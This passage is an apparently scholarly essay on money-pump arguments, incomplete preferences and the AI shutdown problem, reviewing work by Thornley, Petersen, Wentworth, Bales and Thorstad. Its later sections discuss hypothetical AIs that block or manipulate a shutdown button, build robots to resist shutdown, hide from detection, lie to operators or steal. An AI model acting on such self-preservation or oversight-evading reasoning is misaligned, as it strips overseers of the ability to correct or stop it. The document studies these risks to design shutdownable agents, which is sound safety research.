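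The Caprice Rule also works against Gustafsson's trap, in which an agent holding A may get offers of A−, A−− (two dollars worse), B and B− (the beach minus a dollar), in that order. The cautious agent took A− because it didn't trust itself with the later offers. An agent that follows the rule can refuse all four offers and keep A, or refuse the first two and take B. It never takes B−, because it could have had B, so it doesn't need to take A− as a precaution.

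In the improving case, an agent that follows the Caprice Rule never ends up with A, so a contract to turn A into A+ would make no difference.

The agent does have to start planning early enough. In a single-agent version of the one-offer pizza case, an agent with John and David's preferences starts with mushroom or anchovy at random. If it waits to see which pizza it has, then flips a coin about whether to accept any offer, it ends up with mushroom 4 times in 16, anchovy 11 times and pepperoni once. Once it knows its starting pizza, neither accepting nor refusing an offer is a mistake. But if it accepted every offer to swap anchovy for pepperoni, and five in eight offers to swap mushroom for anchovy, it would end up with mushroom 3 times, anchovy 11 times and pepperoni twice. Before it knew its starting pizza, it would therefore have had a reason to sign a contract committing it to these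 better odds. If it plans before that point and can randomize, it can adopt them as its plan without a contract.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a more general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, and proves several theorems about it. The rule builds on Strong Maximality, which Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) as a better account of rational choice than more familiar rules.

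Strong Maximality differs from ordinary maximality only if the agent's preferences are intransitive. Suppose a skier prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and C, a similar vacation in the next valley, but has a preference gap between C and A+. Ordinary maximality permits C, because the skier doesn't prefer anything to it. Strong Maximality first eliminates A, because A+ is better, and then eliminates C, because C is exactly as good as A. If the skier's preferences were transitive, the skier would prefer A+ to C, so ordinary maximality would eliminate C too.

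Petersen's theorems require only Suzumura consistency, not transitivity. Suzumura consistency means that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

At each choice, an agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality does the following:

1. It considers every plan still available. A plan covers all the choices the agent might face later, including those that depend on chance.
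2. It eliminates the plans that aren't strongly maximal according to its present preferences.
3. It eliminates any remaining plan that was worse, at an earlier point, than another plan it could have followed then.
4. It picks any plan that is left.

At the second node of the worsening pump, the vacationer can keep B or take A−. Step 2 allows both, because there is a preference gap between them. Step 3 eliminates A−, because at the first node it was worse than keeping A. The rule uses the past only to choose between plans that the agent's present preferences allow, so Petersen can say that it never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

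### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Some plans work only if the agent will carry them out. Suppose a seller gives people an upgrade worth ten dollars, but only if the seller predicts that they will pay a dollar for it afterward. The seller is good at predicting this but can't force anyone to pay.

A naive agent chooses the best plan at each node without considering whether it will follow through. It plans to pay the dollar, walks across town and gets nothing, because the seller can tell that it wouldn't pay once it had the upgrade. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and considers only plans it would carry out, so it stays at home. A resolute agent goes to the seller, gets the upgrade and pays the dollar, although by then it would prefer not to.

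Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Invulnerability is a stronger condition than avoiding forcing money pumps, which even a myopic agent can do if it follows Strong Maximality and there are no chance events. The table shows the results for agents that plan using Dynamic Strong Maximality.

| Agent | Without chance events | With chance events |
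|---|---|---|
| Naive | Invulnerable | Invulnerable if no event's probability depends on what the agent plans to do after it |
| Sophisticated | Invulnerable | Invulnerable among the plans it would carry out, even without that condition |
| Resolute | Invulnerable | Invulnerable |

The seller's offer breaks the condition for naive agents, because the chance of getting the upgrade depends on what the agent would do after getting it. This doesn't depend on preference gaps, since a naive agent that only wanted money would also walk across town for nothing.

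Petersen doesn't give a formal proof for resolute agents, since by definition they never carry out a plan that was worse than another from an earlier point of view. When naive agents face no chance events, the theorem also shows that they can reach all and only the strongly maximal outcomes, so the rule isn't too strict. The results for cases with chance events assume that the agent has precise probabilities, even though its preferences are incomplete.

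Sophisticated agents normally reason backward from the last choice, but this doesn't determine what they should do at a tie or a preference gap. A standard remedy is to solve the problem once for each way of settling that choice, then pick the best solution. Petersen proves that combining this remedy with Strong Maximality doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid losses, so sophisticated agents need the new rule.

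For example, suppose the skier can take the vacation in the next valley (C) now, or wait and choose between A and A+. Reasoning backward, they see that they would later choose A+ over A. They then compare C only with A+, find a preference gap, and might take C. But C is exactly as good as A, and they could have had A+, which is better than A. They missed this because they had already dropped A from the comparison. Dynamic Strong Maximality compares C with every available plan, including the one that ends in A, so it eliminates C.

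### Trades the agent doesn't foresee

These rules seem to demand a lot of foresight, and real agents often don't know which offers are coming. Thornley replies that an agent can plan to get A+ if it knows A+ will be available after the first swap. If it doesn't know this, it will never notice that it has missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares this loss to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

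Wentworth objects that an agent that thinks ahead may still not know which trades will come up. When someone offers John and David anchovy pizza for their mushroom pizza, they may not know whether they can later swap the anchovy for pepperoni.

Thornley answers that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. Given the vacationer's two utility functions, both subagents prefer the first swap if the chance of later being able to swap B for A+ exceeds one half, so the vacationer should make it. If the chance is below one half, the subagents disagree, so the vacationer may keep A without passing up a lottery they prefer.

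Keeping A might still look like a mistake if an agent should always prefer a gamble that might turn out better and can't turn out worse. If the offer comes, swapping leads to A+, which is better than A. If it doesn't, swapping leads to B, which isn't worse than A.

But Thornley shows that this principle would make the agent's preferences cyclic. Suppose a dollar either way never settles the choice between skiing and the beach, and let B+ be the beach with an extra dollar. For a single coin flip, the principle tells the agent to prefer:

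1. B to a gamble that gives B− on heads and A+ on tails.
2. That gamble to A.
3. A to a gamble that gives A− on heads and B+ on tails.
4. That second gamble to B.

In each comparison, the preferred option is better if the coin lands one way and not worse if it lands the other, yet the series returns to its first option. The principle would therefore replace a preference gap with cyclic preferences, which make forcing money pumps possible.

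The dilemma leaves out agents that know they often overlook opportunities but don't know which ones. If such an agent can estimate how often this happens, it can use the estimate in its plans. For example, it can accept a swap if similar swaps have led to something better often enough. An agent that can't make this estimate wouldn't necessarily benefit from filling its preference gaps, because it would have to know which way to fill them. If the vacationer ranked skiing above the beach, they would miss A+ every time.

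Completing preferences by replacing gaps with indifference wouldn't help either. Petersen notes that an agent indifferent between A and B might also keep A, then discover that B would have led to A+.

### Whether it is irrational to stick to a plan

*Money-Pump Arguments* rejects the idea that an agent can escape money pumps by being resolute. One premise used against resolute choice, as Thornley reports it, is that it is irrational for an agent's preference between two options to depend on what happened in the past. The vacationer always chooses B over A− after turning down A, but might have chosen either if nobody had offered them A. According to the premise, a voucher they can no longer get should not make this difference.

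This objection also applies to agents that aren't fully resolute. Step 3 of Dynamic Strong Maximality depends on the past even when the agent is naive or sophisticated, so it must be dropped if choices may depend only on the remaining options.

Thornley replies that it doesn't matter whether an artificial agent is irrational in this sense, as long as people can build one that makes a plan and sticks to it, which they clearly can. This is a good answer for someone designing an agent, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do if it accepts Gustafsson's premise and wants to be rational by that standard.

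But even that agent could follow the plan. Gustafsson's premises permit the vacationer to take either B or A− at the second node. They rule out the first swap because a permissible choice at the second node could then lead to a loss. The remaining question is whether the vacationer may count on keeping B when taking A− would also be permissible. If they have kept B every time so far, it seems reasonable for them to count on doing so again.

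Resolute choice demands more of an agent whose preferences are cyclic. In an example from Gustafsson (2022), someone trades A for C and C for B, then pays to get A back, preferring each option to the one before. A resolute agent could stop at B, but it would have to refuse a trade that it prefers at that moment. The vacationer who keeps B instead of taking A− doesn't have to act against any preference.

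This difference also helps with an older worry about resolute choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes Edward McClennen's theory of it as a cooperative arrangement between a person's present and future selves, and questions whether it is psychologically feasible. Sophisticated choice is more credible because no future self has to act against its preferences. But sticking to the plan is credible in the same way when there is a preference gap, because the future self is willing to choose either option.

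The future self must remember the plan as well as be willing to follow it. Suppose the vacationer flips a coin between keeping A and swapping it for B. In 1% of the cases where they swap, they forget why and flip a coin at the second node too. Over ten rounds, they have about a 2.5% chance of losing a dollar at least once, compared with 94% without a plan.

A simpler policy is never to choose at random between options the agent can't compare. Danan's *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) shows that systematically randomizing between such options may lead to a money pump, and that the agent can avoid the losses by deliberately selecting one instead. Randomizing is harmless when the agent is indifferent between the options. A vacationer who always selects skiing over the beach is safe in the worsening pump even if they can't remember their earlier choices, but they would miss A+ in the improving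 case. The Caprice Rule allows them to randomize between whole sequences of choices, as long as they then follow the one they picked.

Gustafsson offers arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity similar to his argument for completeness but, as EJT points out, they apply only to agents without preference gaps. If planning lets an agent keep its gaps, these arguments give it no reason to satisfy the other axioms either.

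### What planning costs

Wentworth also complains that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. In Thornley's examples, the agent has no reason to complete its preferences, though it never prefers to leave them incomplete. Wentworth suspects that it lacks a reason because the trees leave out most of the trades that could happen. With many more trades, completing its preferences would have more chances to help.

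Thornley responds that the same reasoning applies to trees of any size. If an agent has a model of what might happen, it can work out what it would do at each later node and treat its present options as lotteries. Adding trades doesn't create a reason for a contract, because the agent can include the new trades in its plan. But this only shows that a good plan exists, and finding it may be hard.

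Suppose an agent faces ten yes-or-no offers in a row, and each answer leads to a different next offer. The tree has 1,023 choices and 1,024 possible endings. An expected utility maximizer can work backward, recording for each choice only the value of the best outcome it can reach from there. This method, dynamic programming, relies on solving each part of the tree separately. According to *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, dynamic programming becomes at best an auxiliary tool if an agent's earlier and later selves cooperate at all, because a choice may then depend on other parts of the tree.

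The problem is less serious for preference gaps. If chance plays no part and the agent's preferences are transitive, it can still work backward and discard any ending that is worse than another it can reach from the same point. At each choice it has to keep a list of the remaining endings instead of one number, and the length of the list depends on which endings it can compare. If the agent couldn't compare any of the 1,024 endings, it would have to keep them all, but none would be worse than another. If it could compare all the ski vacations with each other and all the beach vacations with each other, it would need to keep only the best of each kind.

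Neither planning nor completion may be worth the effort. Bales (2023) examines the argument that advanced AI systems will behave as expected utility maximizers because they will avoid exploitation, and finds that this protection is worth less than it seems. An exploiter has to know an agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the goods involved. Someone who meets these conditions can often exploit an expected utility maximizer too, for example by feeding it false information. Bales also points out that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, even though competition gives companies good reason to avoid expensive mistakes.

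Protecting an agent from exploitation by making its preferences fit the axioms takes effort that could instead go into making it better at something else, such as understanding financial markets. Maximizing expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. Bales therefore expects pressure toward approximate maximization, especially in situations where exploitation is a serious risk. Planning in detail can be intractable too, so this doesn't show that planning is the better remedy. But an agent could plan only when the stakes were high and accept occasional small losses otherwise.

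Bales points out another disadvantage for an agent that changes its preferences or builds a successor. If the agent prefers C to A and its successor prefers A to C, the successor may pay to swap C for A, which the original agent considers worse. Bales's example involves cyclic preferences, and the disadvantage is smaller when preferences are merely incomplete. If the vacationer came to rank the beach first, they might pay a dollar to swap A for B and end up with B−, which they don't currently consider worse than A.

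Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how advanced AI systems will behave, though he doesn't develop the point. He thinks the argument for continuity fails more clearly, because nobody has constructed a true money pump for it. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid any chance, however small, of some bad outcome. This may be a bad trade, but it slightly reduces the agent's risk, so it isn't a sure loss. Completing an agent's preferences would therefore not be enough to make it an expected utility maximizer.

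An agent with incomplete preferences can reduce the computation needed for planning by temporarily using a utility function. It can give its subagents any positive weights, use the weighted sum to work backward through the decision tree with one number per choice, and carry out the resulting plan, which will be undominated. It can pick new weights for a new, unrelated tree, but it has to keep the same weights until it finishes the current plan. Changing them halfway could lead it to swap A for B and then B for A−, which is worse than A.

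## Whether planning fills the gaps in practice

An agent that plans can keep its preference gaps and still behave as though it had none. Suppose the vacationer decides at the start to go to the beach (B) and then turns down every ski voucher. They are acting like someone who ranks the beach above skiing. If every agent that plans well ends up like this, it hardly matters whether such agents have a reason to complete their preferences, because they will act as if they had completed them anyway.

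In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen considers the worry that an agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality, Petersen's planning rule, will act as though its preferences were complete once it has faced enough choices. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it won't happen. In the comments, Wentworth answers that the rule only moves the trammelling to the first step. The agent picks one of its permissible plans, and afterwards it acts on whatever complete preferences fit that plan. Nobody can tell in advance which preferences those will be, but Wentworth doesn't think that helps. If an agent's gaps filled gradually and unpredictably, we would still say that they had filled.

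### A mule between hay and water

For Petersen, trammelling occurs only if the set of options the agent may choose gets smaller. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will eat the hay. But it was equally free to choose the water when it set off, and walking toward the hay doesn't change that.

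The vacationer's choices work the same way. Suppose they can choose skiing (A), skiing plus a dollar (A+) or the beach (B), and they choose B. If they preferred B to A+, they would choose B again the next time they saw this menu, but they might choose A+. Indifference between B and A+ can't explain this, because they would then always choose the beach plus a dollar (B+) over A+, and they don't.

In a longer example of Petersen's, the vacationer takes two vacations. For the first they can choose A or B+, and for the second A+ or B. The only pair they must avoid is A followed by B, because B+ followed by A+ would give them a better ski vacation and a better beach vacation. No complete ranking of single vacations allows all three of the other pairs. To allow either choice the first time, the ranking would have to place A and B+ equally. But then A+ would rank above B, and the vacationer could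 never choose B the second time.

Petersen grants that we can always rationalize an agent's past choices. Predicting what the agent will do next is harder, and a complete ranking fitted to its past choices can get this wrong. A commenter responds that if a complete ranking could have produced the same behaviour, we might as well build an agent with that ranking.

Petersen's point about prediction is a good answer to Wentworth if the agent will face the choice again. But Petersen treats any later choice as a continuation of the same decision tree, so an agent that planned for its whole existence would choose one plan arbitrarily and then carry it out. It might plan to ski in some years and go to the beach in others, which would show that it doesn't simply rank one above the other. But it might also plan to go to the beach every year, and then nothing it did would reveal the gap in its preferences.

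### What an agent's choices reveal

Wentworth eventually traces much of the disagreement to two meanings of "preference". The word can refer to the preferences an agent feeds into its decision rule, or to its revealed preferences, which an observer would infer from its behaviour. The two can differ, as when someone has a preference gap but goes to the beach every year out of habit.

Petersen is wary of inferring preferences from choices. Someone who picks A over B may prefer A, be indifferent, or be unable to compare the two. Under uncertainty, the choice also depends on their beliefs, so an observer cannot determine both their preferences and their beliefs from the choice alone.

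Petersen's test is whether the agent chooses arbitrarily between two outcomes. Wentworth has a more demanding test in mind, which is whether the agent will spend resources to turn one outcome into the other. An agent can pass Petersen's test and fail Wentworth's. For example, the vacationer might pick the beach by flipping a coin, then pay a dollar to stop anyone from switching their booking back to skiing. They had no preference at the start, and their preferences still permit them to pay, because they have a gap between skiing and the beach minus a dollar. But they resist the switch just as much as someone who had always preferred the beach.

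In *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Wentworth grants that designers can choose which decision rule an agent uses, but adds that a new rule isn't automatically enough. An agent that follows something like the Caprice Rule might still spend resources to move between outcomes that we wanted it to have no preference about.

### Offers the agent never imagined

Petersen's argument about permissible plans assumes that the agent has at least considered what might happen. Suppose instead that the vacationer swaps A for B and expects no further offers. The seller then offers A−, the ski vacation minus a dollar. The vacationer has to keep B to avoid ending up with A− when they could have kept A. So they will reliably choose B over A−, although they have no preference between them. Petersen accepts that we could call this trammelling.

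Petersen then proves some limits on trammelling in cases without chance events. If the surprise consists only of new routes to outcomes the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs. The outcome the agent was heading for is still available and permissible, and so is any other outcome that was permissible at the start and that the agent can still reach.

If new outcomes appear, the limit depends on how the agent's options group together. Suppose they fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The best option in each class always stays permissible, because the agent can't compare it with anything in another class. If there are five classes, there will always be at least five options among which the agent may choose arbitrarily when they are available, however many new outcomes appear.

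The vacationer's options don't divide into classes like this. They can't compare A with B, but they would take a beach vacation with a million dollars over A. That vacation is comparable with both A and B, so we can't put A and B in separate classes. Petersen's weaker result for such agents is that choice stays open between options the agent can't compare, provided it prefers no other option to either of them.

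The classes do exist for the artificial agents that Thornley wants to build. Each length of run is a class, because no bonus is large enough to make these agents prefer a longer run to a shorter one. But if an agent ranks ten short runs and ten long ones, it has a gap in each of the 100 pairs of a short run with a long one, and Petersen's limit protects only the gap between the best short run and the best long one. Any of the other 99 could fill if the agent had already turned down something better. Petersen concludes that we have to check case by case whether the gaps that matter will survive.

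### Why designers want a gap at the shutdown button

Petersen, Thornley and Wentworth are all concerned with the case of an AI system that has a shutdown button. Its designers want it to pursue one goal while the button is unpressed and to switch to another, presumably shutting itself down, if somebody presses the button. An AI that has only the first goal has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If the designers compensate by making shutdown more attractive, the AI may press the button itself.

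If the AI had complete preferences, the designers would have to make it value a short run and a long run exactly equally. Any improvement to the long run would then give it a reason to resist shutdown, and any improvement to the short run would give it a reason to seek shutdown. Thornley cites two theorems, one by Soares and colleagues (2015), which imply that, under conditions that seem innocuous, agents with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference about when humans shut them down.

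Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion from the behaviour that designers want. Suppose nobody presses the button in outcomes A1 and A2, but somebody does in B1. The designers want the AI to spend resources on turning A1 into A2, since otherwise it would be useless. But they don't want it to spend anything on moving between B1 and either of the others. No utility function fits this behaviour, because the three outcomes have the same structure as A, A+ and B in the vacation case. An AI that behaves as its designers want must therefore have a gap in its revealed preferences.

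Arbitrary choice isn't enough for this purpose, because an AI that flipped a coin to decide whether to block the button would show no preference about shutdown but would still block the button half the time. In a comment on *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Thornley hopes that if designers train an AI to choose at random between runs of different lengths, it will also become unwilling to give anything up to make one length more likely. Thornley describes this as a hypothesis about how artificial agents will turn out.

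### Manipulating the button without pressing it more often

Wentworth's main worry is that an AI could go through B1 to get from A1 to A2, as in the button example from the discussion of contracts. There, the chance of A1 fell from 40% to 10%, while the chance of B1 stayed at 50%. To achieve this, the AI has to press the button in 30 out of 100 cases when people would have left it alone, and stop them from pressing it in another 30. People still see the button pressed half the time, but they succeed in only 20 of the 50 cases when they want to press it.

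Philosophers disagree about whether an agent with gaps must regard such a shift as an improvement. According to Stochastic Dominance, an agent must prefer one gamble to another if the first gives the same chances of outcomes the agent likes better. The AI must then prefer the shift, which replaces a 30% chance of A1 with a 30% chance of A2. But according to Statewise Maximality, an agent needn't prefer one gamble to another if the first is certain not to lead to an outcome the agent prefers to the other's. Whenever the shift changes the outcome, it replaces one where the button is unpressed with one where it is pressed, or the reverse, and the AI has no preference between those. So the AI may leave the button alone. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the first principle against the second in cases like this, which supports Wentworth's view that the shift counts as an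 improvement.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes a version that happens over time. An AI arranges to reactivate in more favourable circumstances, then lets itself become inactive to avoid detection. It goes from a state where its shutdown button is unpressed to one where it is pressed, then to a better unpressed state. If the AI refuses this plan because it can't compare the pressed and unpressed states, it passes up a certain gain, but if it accepts, it manipulates the button.

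Petersen replies that the planning rule permits the agent to end up with either A+ or B, so the agent has no reason to favour one over the other. The commenter points out that the rule still forbids A. If the agent holds A and can reach A+ only through B, it must trade A for B at the first step, although it has no preference between them.

Petersen is right about where the agent may end up, but the commenter's point matters more in the button case. It doesn't matter if a vacationer briefly holds a beach voucher on the way to a better ski vacation, but an AI that passes through B has already interfered with the button, even if the rule would have let it stay there.

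### Why filling gaps wouldn't make an agent block the button

Thornley replies that an AI can strictly prefer not to resist shutdown, and that trammelling only adds strict preferences where there were gaps and doesn't overturn existing ones.

Thornley illustrates this with an AI that cares only about making paperclips. It can leave its shutdown button alone or block it. If it blocks the button, it makes one fewer paperclip in the first period, but a second period becomes much more likely.

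| | Shut down after one period | Shut down after two periods | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | (1), with probability 0.9 | (1, 2), with probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Block the button | (0), with probability 0.1 | (0, 2), with probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

The numbers in brackets are the paperclips that the AI makes in each period. An AI that maximized its expected total would block the button, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. But leaving the button alone is better if we compare the options separately for each shutdown time. If shutdown comes after one period, leaving the button alone gives 1 paperclip and blocking it gives none. If shutdown comes after two, leaving it alone gives 3 and blocking it gives 2.

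Thornley wants AIs to always choose one option over another if it is better given some length of run and at least as good given every other length. Thornley now calls this condition Neutrality, and called a similar one Timestep Dominance in earlier work. An AI that satisfies it never shifts probability between different lengths of run when doing so makes things worse given some length and no better given any other.

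Before any trammelling, the AI has a gap between (1) and (0, 2), since these runs differ in length. In a comment on *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Thornley argues that a competent AI won't get the chance to fill this gap. Filling it in favour of (0, 2) might seem to lead the AI to block the button. But to fill it, the AI would first have to face a choice between (1) and (0, 2), with no chance of anything else, and later face the choice in the table, where (1, 2) is also possible. That would require giving (1, 2) a probability of zero and later raising it, which an agent that updates its beliefs by conditioning on evidence never does. Thornley calls this new thinking and isn't yet confident in it.

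The reply also depends on resistance requiring the AI to give something up. Another commenter lists ways in which it might not. An AI could seize the button while it had nothing else to do, or lie to its operators because gathering true data took more resources. If the button needed repairs, letting it break could take fewer resources than maintaining it.

Thornley thinks that such cases will be rare, because resisting almost always uses time, energy or computing power that the AI could have used to pursue its goals. Designers can make them rarer by training the AI to dislike resisting, even if the training works only patchily. But an AI might still build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. It doesn't give up any paperclips by doing this, so Neutrality doesn't rule it out. Thornley proposes installing several shutdown mechanisms, so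 that the AI is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

The example in the table doesn't settle Wentworth's case, however. In the table's example, blocking the button makes a longer run more likely without making a run of either length any better. In Wentworth's case, the route from A1 through B1 to A2 leaves the chance of a press unchanged but improves what happens when nobody presses, raising the share of A2 among those outcomes from 20% to 80%. If this manipulation used no resources, and the run were always short when the button was pressed and long when it wasn't, Neutrality would require the manipulation.

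### Complete preferences that ignore the odds of shutdown

Neutrality often doesn't settle which option to choose. Suppose an AI can earn its user $1 in the first period and nothing in the second, or nothing in the first and $3 in the second. The first option is better if shutdown comes after one period, and the second is better if it comes after two. To be useful, the AI needs a way to weigh the two options against each other.

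Thornley therefore adds conditions that lead to a stronger principle, Neutrality+. An AI that satisfies it chooses X over Y whenever

Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ),

where Xᵢ is what X yields if the run has length i, uᵢ is the AI's expected utility function for runs of that length, and the sum covers every length that has some chance of happening. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in the formula. If a dollar counts equally at each length, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the quick dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the AI invests. In the paperclip case, leaving the button scores 4 and blocking it scores 2.

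The designers decide how much each length counts by training the AI to be indifferent between certain gambles, such as an even chance of an extra dollar in a short run and an even chance of an extra dollar in a long one. If they want the AI to act as though short runs were half as likely as long ones, they can make an extra dollar in a short run count as much as an extra 50 cents in a long one. The AI then behaves like someone who is certain that they can't affect how long they will live, even if it knows that it can.

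Once the AI is deployed, its preferences between the options it faces are complete. Thornley argues that a competent agent gives every length of run at least a small probability, whatever it does. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no evidence could raise that probability, and the agent might bet everything against that length in return for nothing. So every option it faces in deployment offers some chance of every length, and the formula ranks any two such options. Gaps remain only between options such as a run that is certain to be short and one that is certain to be long, which the AI faces in training.

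Planning can't fill those gaps in deployment, because the AI never has to choose between the options it leaves unranked. In a sense, Thornley concedes the completeness that worried Wentworth. But the completed preferences give no weight to how likely each length of run is, so they are not the ones Wentworth feared.

An AI like this also doesn't maximize expected utility over everything it might face, because it violates the independence axiom. In another of Thornley's examples, it has to choose between two lotteries.

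| | Shut down after one period | Shut down after two periods |
|---|---|---|
| X | (1), with probability 0.8 | (1, 5), with probability 0.2 |
| Y | (1), with probability 0.2 | (0, 5), with probability 0.8 |

The AI prefers X to Y, since X is just as good in a short run and gives 6 instead of 5 in a long one. Suppose we flip a coin, and on heads the AI gets (1, 0) whatever it chose. A long run is then worth 1.83 on average with X and 2.78 with Y, so the AI prefers Y. The average is higher with Y because Y makes the good long run more common, which gives the bad one less weight.

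Agents that violate independence can be money-pumped, and Thornley acknowledges that this might lead an AI to modify its preferences. EJT's earlier point that Gustafsson's argument for independence doesn't apply to agents with gaps helps less here, because the AI has no gaps among the options it faces. So even if an agent has no reason to fill its gaps, it may have a reason to change the preferences that its designers built on them.

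### Acting before the news arrives

Because of the same violation, the AI sometimes has a reason to arrange in advance to resist shutdown. Thornley adapts an example from Soares and colleagues, who call this managing the news. An AI will earn $1 in each of two periods, and a coin toss will then bring good or bad news. If the news is bad, the AI will run for a third period but earn nothing in it. If the news is good, it could earn $3 in the third period, but humans will probably shut it down first. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the news is good.

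| | Shut down after two periods | Third period earns nothing | Third period earns $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Robot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the AI runs for only two periods, it earns $2 with or without the robot. If it runs for three, it expects to earn $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it. Neutrality therefore requires the AI to build the robot if doing so is free. The AI builds it because a third period, if there is one, is then more likely to be a good one, not because the robot makes a third period more likely. Wentworth's route from A1 to A2 is attractive for the same reason.

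A cost can change whether the AI builds the robot. If the robot costs $1, the AI won't build it under Neutrality+, because its score falls from 4.5 to 3.33. But if a dollar counts equally at each length, the AI would pay up to about 42 cents. A trivial cost is enough to prevent this kind of resistance in the paperclip case, but here the cost has to outweigh what the AI gains by steering its longer runs toward good outcomes.

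Thornley expects AIs to have few opportunities like this, because they have to bind themselves, or something else they control, before the news arrives. After good news, resisting shutdown would again mean giving something up to make a longer run more likely, and a neutral AI won't do that.

This is hard to reconcile with the planning that is supposed to protect the gaps in the AI's preferences. Thornley's answer to money pumps is to train AIs to make a plan and stick to it. But an AI that stuck to every plan could plan to resist if the news was good, and wouldn't need a robot. Designers would have to train a weaker habit, in which the AI keeps to its plan when it has no preference against doing so, and otherwise reconsiders. This habit is enough for the vacationer to keep B instead of taking A−. An AI with this habit would abandon a plan to resist once the good news came, but it might still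 want the robot because it would know this in advance.

Thornley also argues that a neutral AI would be bad at hiding what it was doing. Suppose it can build the robot secretly for $1, with a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, or openly for 50 cents, with a 99% chance. It will build the robot openly, because that saves 50 cents and it ignores the chance of shutdown. Its overseers can then turn it off and retrain it.

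If an easy and secret method did exist, Thornley thinks the AI would probably use it to shut itself down immediately after any news except the best possible. Nearly all its longer runs would then be good, so it would gain little by also arranging to resist shutdown. The AI would be fairly safe, but it would rarely stay on long enough to be useful.

An AI might also treat its own survival as evidence of its power. Suppose that if it blocked the button and was still running in the second period, it would conclude that it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Neutrality then no longer rules out blocking. Thornley replies that surviving after a token effort to block the button would be even stronger evidence, so the AI would make only a token effort. In the example, this raises its chance of reaching a second period from 0.1 to 0.1001.

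### What it costs to ignore the odds

An AI that ignores its chances of being shut down can be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an AI can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it will earn another $100 if it is still running in the next period. It has a 99% chance of reaching that period if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. The user can expect about $100 if the AI works and $3 if it steals. But stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the AI reaches the next period, so an AI that ignores those chances steals.

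Thornley proposes shutting the AI down, which it won't resist, and retraining it to care about not stealing. This works if people notice the problem before the AI does serious damage. They also have to repeat the process for each new kind of recklessness.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. On that argument, you will prefer to have kept the money whether or not you go to jail, so you should never pay. The argument fails because people who don't pay are more likely to go to jail.

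Thornley anticipates this objection with a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. Whether or not someone smashes your windshield, you would rather have kept the $10, but you should pay because it makes an intact windshield much more likely. That reason applies to you because you prefer paying and having an intact windshield to not paying and having a smashed one. The AI has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. But its users care how long it runs, so they are worse off in the way Thorstad describes.

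Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax, and illustrates it with experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid. In Thorstad's example, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which gives it time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. An agent with Thornley's kind of gap chooses at random between the short game and the long one, and collects as many coins as it can in either. If we add coins that only the long game leaves time to reach, the ordinary agent collects them every time, while the other still plays the short game half the time, so the difference between them can grow without limit.

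Outside such games, Thornley's agents wouldn't choose at random in this way, because all their options would give some chance of every run length. They would still give up nothing to extend a run, however much their users stood to gain.

Thorstad doubts that the tax is justified, because an AI may not need a gap in its preferences to accept shutdown. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat something disgusting until told to drop it, and then prefers to drop it. An AI could likewise prefer to keep running until someone asked it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request would be evidence that continuing might do serious harm, and an AI that cared about human preferences would also have a reason to respect the request itself.

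Preferences like these can be complete, and they deal well with an AI that has already received a request, but less well with one that acts early to prevent the request. Thorstad answers that an AI with some concern for people wouldn't go that far, at least when the result would be a catastrophe. Even an AI that often fails to do what people want can care enough to heed an emphatic warning. Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where training has failed to produce even that much concern, so how large a safety tax is worth accepting depends on how likely that failure is.

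## Designers and training as the source of completeness

A short-sighted vacationer who keeps a ski voucher (A) never learns that swapping it for a beach voucher (B) would have led to a ski voucher plus a dollar (A+), so missing the extra dollar gives them no reason to change their preferences. But a designer who knew which offers were coming could set the vacationer's preferences in advance, as Wentworth and Lorell suggest.

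This revives the contract argument and removes some of its difficulties. The subagents don't have to find a deal, divide the gain or keep their promises, because the designer builds the odds of each swap into the agent. If the designer has predicted the offers correctly, every subagent does better.

Thornley points out that money-pump arguments were supposed to show that an advanced agent would turn itself into a utility maximizer, whatever its designers wanted, whereas the new argument is about what designers would choose. Designers may have a reason to complete the agent's preferences if they want it to do well by those preferences and can't make it plan ahead. But they have a reason to leave them incomplete if they want the agent to have no preference about when people shut it down. Thornley grants that gradient descent might make incomplete preferences hard to preserve, but that would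 be a problem with training, not a reason for the agent to change itself.

### Two money pumps that cancel out

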